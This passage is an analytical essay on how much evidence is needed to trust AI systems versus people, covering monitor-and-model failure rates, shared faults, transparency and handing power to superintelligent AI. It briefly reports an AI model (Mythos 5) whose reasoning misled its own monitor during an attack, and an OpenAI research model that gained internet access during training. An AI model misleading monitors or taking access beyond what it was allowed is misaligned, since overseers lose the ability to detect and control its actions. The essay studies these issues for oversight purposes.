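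The reviews also cover the safeguards separately from the model, which could allow a low rate of harm to be demonstrated with far fewer tests. Suppose an agent attempts something harmful in fewer than one task in 10,000, and a monitor misses fewer than one in 100 of those attempts. If the failures are independent, harm will occur in fewer than one task in a million. Demonstrating the agent's rate takes about 30,000 tasks with no harmful attempt, and demonstrating the monitor's takes about 300 staged attempts, all of which it must stop. Testing the whole system directly would take 3 million tasks.

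The multiplication has the same weakness as it does for redundant programs. In the Mythos 5 incident, the reasoning that accompanied the model's attack also misled the monitor, so the two failures were not independent. If a monitor stops every staged attempt but misses the real ones for a similar reason, harm could still occur in one task in 10,000. Developers can reduce the risk by giving different monitors different information, but they would still need evidence of how often the model and all the monitors fail together.

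Real incidents provide a little evidence of how reliably monitoring works. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access during training. The monitoring system detected the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. This is encouraging, but one detection in one known incident puts a 95% lower bound of only 5% on the share of such incidents that the system would detect, and the count excludes any incidents that nobody noticed.

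Monitored use by staff can supply many more trials before release. If staff gave a model 100,000 tasks and a perfect monitor found no serious failure, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about one in 33,000. These tasks are real, so the result does not depend on how well a simulation resembles ordinary work. The bound applies to public use only if the public's tasks are similar to the staff's. OpenAI expects public release to bring more varied tasks and some users who deliberately try to make the model cause harm.

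## Whether people and AI should meet the same standard of proof

Societies let people make grave decisions without proof that they will decide well. A surgeon or a head of government can start work even though nobody has tested them for long enough to demonstrate a very low failure rate. This suggests an argument for treating AI in the same way:

1. Testing cannot show that a person has a very low rate of grave failures.
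2. Testing cannot show this for an AI system either.
3. People reasonably trust other people with grave decisions anyway.
4. If missing proof is no reason by itself to refuse a person, it is no reason by itself to refuse an AI system.

On this argument, a lack of such proof does not by itself justify refusing AI. Someone who accepts this can still refuse a particular system because it behaved badly in tests, or because nobody could remove it once it was in charge. The argument applies only to critics who object that nobody has proved the system safe but do not ask for such proof from people.

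### Testing the premises

The claim about people holds for individual drivers and surgeons, although the overall record of drivers still gives a good estimate of the average for a new group. The claim about AI is too strong for short conversations, because developers can test billions of them if they can recognise the failures. It is more plausible for long tasks and serious decisions, which tests reproduce poorly.

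People trust each other partly out of necessity. Until recently only people could make such decisions, so refusing everyone who lacked proof would have meant nobody made them. A passenger who falls ill at sea will accept the only doctor aboard, whatever the doctor's record. If there are two doctors, the passenger can compare the evidence for each. Someone choosing between a person and an AI system can make a similar comparison.

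This trust also comes with conditions. Higher courts can overrule a judge, voters can remove a president, and a bank may require two employees to open its vault. People's track record comes from working under such checks. Treating AI equally would therefore mean putting it under checks that work as well on it, and a supporter of the argument can readily accept that.

The last premise holds only if people and AI do not differ in any other way that matters to the assessor, and critics of equal treatment think they do.

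### Each new model as a population of one

The records of other people provide evidence about how a new employee will perform. Earlier AI models provide much less evidence about a new one, because all copies of a model have the same faults and so count as a single case. Ten thousand copies of one model at work provide evidence about that model, but very little about the next one.

An assessor could treat a developer's earlier models as the population. If ten earlier models had all proved acceptable, the rule that Littlewood and Strigini applied to developers' past projects would give the next one a 92% chance of being acceptable. Even this figure is generous, because developers build new models to do things that the old ones couldn't. A 17-year-old who passes the driving test this year is much more like last year's 17-year-olds than a new model is like earlier ones.

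The advantage of a human record shrinks as posts become rarer, because a rare post may have had hardly more past holders than a developer has had earlier models. Assessors also know a good deal about human motives from ordinary life, which helps them judge candidates for a rare post but has not let them reliably identify the few who will abuse the post.

### Equal failure rates with unequal consequences

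Suppose a doctor makes a fatal mistake in one of every 100,000 decisions and makes 5,000 decisions a year. That averages one fatal mistake every 20 years. A model with the same failure rate that makes 10 million decisions a year would average 100 a year.

The model does the work of 2,000 doctors, who together would also make 100 fatal mistakes a year. At the same error rate, the model adds fatal mistakes only if it makes decisions that nobody would otherwise have made. That could easily happen, because people ask for more advice when it is cheap. If the number of decisions tripled, so would the number of fatal mistakes, although the extra advice might also save lives.

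Scale is more dangerous when combined with a shared fault. Imagine 10,000 clinics, each with one doctor who has a 1% chance of causing a death in any year, independently of the others. Now suppose all the clinics use the same model instead, and each year there is a 1% chance that a change, such as the arrival of a new drug, exposes a fault that causes one death in every clinic.

| | 10,000 independent doctors | One model in 10,000 clinics |
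|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths per year | 100 | 100 |
| Deaths in a typical year | About 80 to 120 | 0 |
| Chance of a year with no deaths | Practically zero | 99% |
| Chance of 10,000 deaths in a year | Practically zero | 1% |

The two arrangements would also produce very different evidence. One year would be enough to estimate the doctors' average rate to within about 20%. The model has a 90% chance of going ten years without a death, so ten such years would barely distinguish it from a perfect model. They would include 100,000 years of clinic work but only ten independent trials of the shared fault. It would take about 300 years without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that the fault has less than a 1% chance of appearing each year. An assessor can therefore have good reason to demand more evidence about the model than about the doctors, even if both would cause the same number of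 deaths on average.

People disagree about whether the spread matters for its own sake. Someone who counts only expected deaths will have no preference between the two columns. Others will prefer the doctors because hospitals can cope with 100 deaths spread over a year but not with 10,000 at once, and because a society may not recover from a large enough disaster.

On the other hand, engineers can correct a shared fault everywhere as soon as they find it, whereas retraining 10,000 doctors would take much longer. If the clinics noticed the fault after 50 deaths and switched the model off, the expected number of deaths would fall from 100 a year to one every two years. This assumes that the deaths happen slowly enough for someone to notice the fault in time.

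Human mistakes are not always independent either. For decades, doctors in many countries advised parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts, which increases the risk of sudden infant death. Clinics could also limit the damage by using models from several companies, although Kim and colleagues found that such models often make the same mistakes.

### What testers can do with a model but not with a person

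An employer cannot test a candidate's honesty by staging 10,000 bribes, because the candidate would soon notice. But testers can offer the same bribe to 10,000 copies of a model, each of which has no memory of the other tests. If every copy refuses, the upper bound on the model's chance of accepting is about three in 10,000, compared with 95% for a person who has refused one staged bribe.

The bound on the model's failure rate applies only to that bribe in that setting, and it means little if the model recognises the test. The tested version can at least stay in use unchanged until its developer replaces it, whereas a person may fall ill, run into debt or grow careless. When tests resemble real use, an AI system may be able to meet a standard of proof that no individual person could.

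### Transparency and double standards

When assessors can't observe enough failures to estimate a rate, they may want to know how the decision-maker reaches its decisions. Philosophers have debated whether this demand is fair to machines. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) worry that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard of transparency, possibly because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. They review evidence that much human decision-making is also hard to explain, and argue that AI is in some respects little worse than people, or even better.

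Research by Andrea Bonezzi of New York University and colleagues supports part of this diagnosis. Young (2022) explains in an article about their work that some US states require companies that use algorithms in hiring to explain the steps of the process, although judges, recruiters and doctors do not have to explain every decision. Bonezzi and colleagues think people object more to algorithms than to human decision-makers because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide.

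Günther and Kasirzadeh argue in *Algorithmic and human decision making* that algorithms should be held to a higher standard of transparency than people in two kinds of situation. There is a case for this even if people and AI are equally hard to explain, because people are more familiar. Other people can guess what might mislead a recruiter who cannot explain a hunch, because they recognise the recruiter's motives and blind spots. But a model may agree with recruiters on thousands of applications and then misjudge one that no recruiter would find difficult.

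How much transparency an assessor needs also depends on how many failures there are to count. If a hospital has checked a model's readings of a million scans, it can rely on the model without knowing much about how it works, as long as the next scans are similar. For a decision that comes up once a decade, an account of how the model decides may be most of the evidence available. The complaint about a double standard is therefore stronger for routine decisions than for rare, grave ones. Engineers can also record a model's internal activations in more detail than anyone can record a surgeon's brain activity, so a stricter requirement might be easier for AI to meet.

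### An absolute failure rate

Some of the disagreement comes from applying different standards without saying so. A regulator can set an absolute limit, such as one catastrophe in a billion hours, and apply it to any person or machine doing the job. The rule is formally equal, but no individual could demonstrate such a rate, so nobody would qualify for a dangerous job. Aviation regulators apply their limit to failure conditions in the aircraft's systems, not to pilots.

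An absolute limit makes most sense when society can do without the activity. Nobody has to build a particular reactor, for instance, so a regulator can refuse every proposed design. But society needs emergency surgery, so a regulator can't refuse every candidate to perform it.

### Better than the person replaced

A regulator can instead require AI to do better than the people who do the work now. The public seems to want driverless cars to do much better. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk, and compared the answers for driverless and human-driven cars. Driverless cars had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven cars to be equally tolerable. Half the respondents hoped for about one hundredth of the current risk.

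Driverless cars would have to travel between 1.1 and 1.4 billion miles without a death before anyone could conclude, with 95% confidence, that they are four to five times as safe as human drivers. Waymo's fleet would need roughly six or seven years to drive that far at its early 2026 pace. Showing that the cars are a hundred times as safe would take 27.5 billion miles without a death, or nearly 140 years at the same pace.

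In three studies with 4,566 participants, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021, *How safe is safe enough?*) also found that people demand extremely high levels of safety from self-driving cars. They attribute this partly to an aversion to algorithms and partly to people's belief that they drive better than average.

The aversion looks like a double standard, but the belief about one's own driving does not. A driver who really is five times as safe as average has good reason to want a car at least that safe. Most drivers can be safer than average, because a few very dangerous ones raise the average crash rate, but no more than half can be safer than the median driver. Whether the car is safer therefore depends on whether it replaces a typical driver, a careful one or a drunk one.

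The comparison also leaves out what happens to people once AI has taken over the work. Legal Theory Blog's *Smith on Artificial Agency and the Surrender of Human Agency* (2026) presents an essay by the law professor Thomas Smith on machines whose advice is reliably better than the decision-maker's own judgment. Smith accepts that following such advice is often rational. But if people follow it throughout their careers, in institutions that ask for reasons only when someone departs from it, they may lose the abilities that human control depends on. A doctor who has to step in ten years later might then fail more often than the doctor in the original comparison.

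### Acceptable expected harm

The third standard asks whether the expected harm is acceptable, given everything the assessor doesn't know. Suppose a person fails in one decision in 1,000. An assessor is 90% sure that an AI system fails in only one decision in 10,000, but thinks there is a 10% chance that it fails in one in 100. Its expected failure rate is

0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00109

The system's expected failure rate is slightly higher than the person's. The system probably fails a tenth as often as the person, but the small chance that it fails ten times as often outweighs the likely benefit.

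A short trial could reverse the result. Over 300 decisions, the assessor expects about 0.33 failures from the system and 0.30 from the person, so the trial adds little risk. If the system completes the trial without a failure, the chance that it is the worse kind falls from 10% to about 0.6%, and its expected failure rate falls to 1.6 in 10,000, about a sixth of the person's. Kalra and Groves used a similar standard when they compared how many lives driverless cars would save if released early or late.

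For the gravest decisions, an assessor may learn almost nothing from such a trial. Suppose the 10% doubt is about a fault that causes one decision in a million to kill a million people. The expected harm is one death for every ten decisions. It would be almost the same after 300 decisions without a failure, because a system with the fault would almost certainly pass too. Whether to use the system then depends on whether the assessor can justify the 10%.

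The same calculation works for a human candidate. An assessor can hold people and AI to this same standard and still reach different conclusions, because the evidence behind the probabilities differs.

### Power that nobody has held

In November 2026, AI leaders argued publicly about whether people should hand decisions to superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than any person. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) described the view of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and others that refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical once AI can demonstrably outperform every person at tasks such as preventing disasters. Proponents compare this with driverless cars, saying people should drive far less once statistics show the cars to be safer.

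Driving is relatively easy to test because crashes are common enough to count and human drivers provide a benchmark. Even so, Waymo's record does not yet show whether its cars have fatal crashes at a lower rate than human drivers. A government that wanted similar evidence about how AI handles wars or financial crises would have very few cases to compare.

Amodei rejected the suggestion that people should surrender free will to AI. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, reported that he opposes handing over governance but sees a stronger case for letting AI drive cars, design cancer drugs or write software, because doing so would clearly be desirable in many cases and save many lives. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes him as arguing that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes".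 This objection to AI government, like other executives' appeals to human agency, would still apply if somebody proved that the AI never failed.

The British government did appeal to evidence about reliability. The leaders of its AI Security Institute wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on 29 November that nobody knows how to ensure that a model consistently acts as its developers intend (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). Employers don't know how to ensure this of their staff either, so this alone does not justify treating AI differently.

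The letter also warned that no reliable evidence shows that current safety techniques can ensure the safety of more capable systems. A good record with today's models may therefore be a poor guide to later ones. Burnham responded in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) that people must always retain control over AI systems and that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks.

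Promoting a person to a post with far more power raises a similar problem. If nobody has ever held that much power, the upper bound on the chance that the first holder, human or AI, will abuse it is 100%. Neither a politician's honest service in less powerful posts nor a model's clean test runs can lower this bound, so an assessor has to rely on other evidence about the candidate.

The writer Scott Alexander would let a godlike AI choose humanity's direction if people were satisfied that it was fully aligned, meaning that its goals matched what they wanted. Teslo (2026) objects in *Handing over humanity* that it is unclear how anyone could ever determine whether an AI is fully aligned. The same question applies to a human ruler with equal power, and someone who holds both to the same standard may decide to trust neither.

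A supporter of AI could reply that somebody or something will end up with this power anyway, so the choice is like the sick passenger's choice between two doctors, and the AI might be the better candidate. An opponent could answer that people can divide the power among many holders who check one another, so nobody has to prove that any single person or model is reliable enough to hold all of it.
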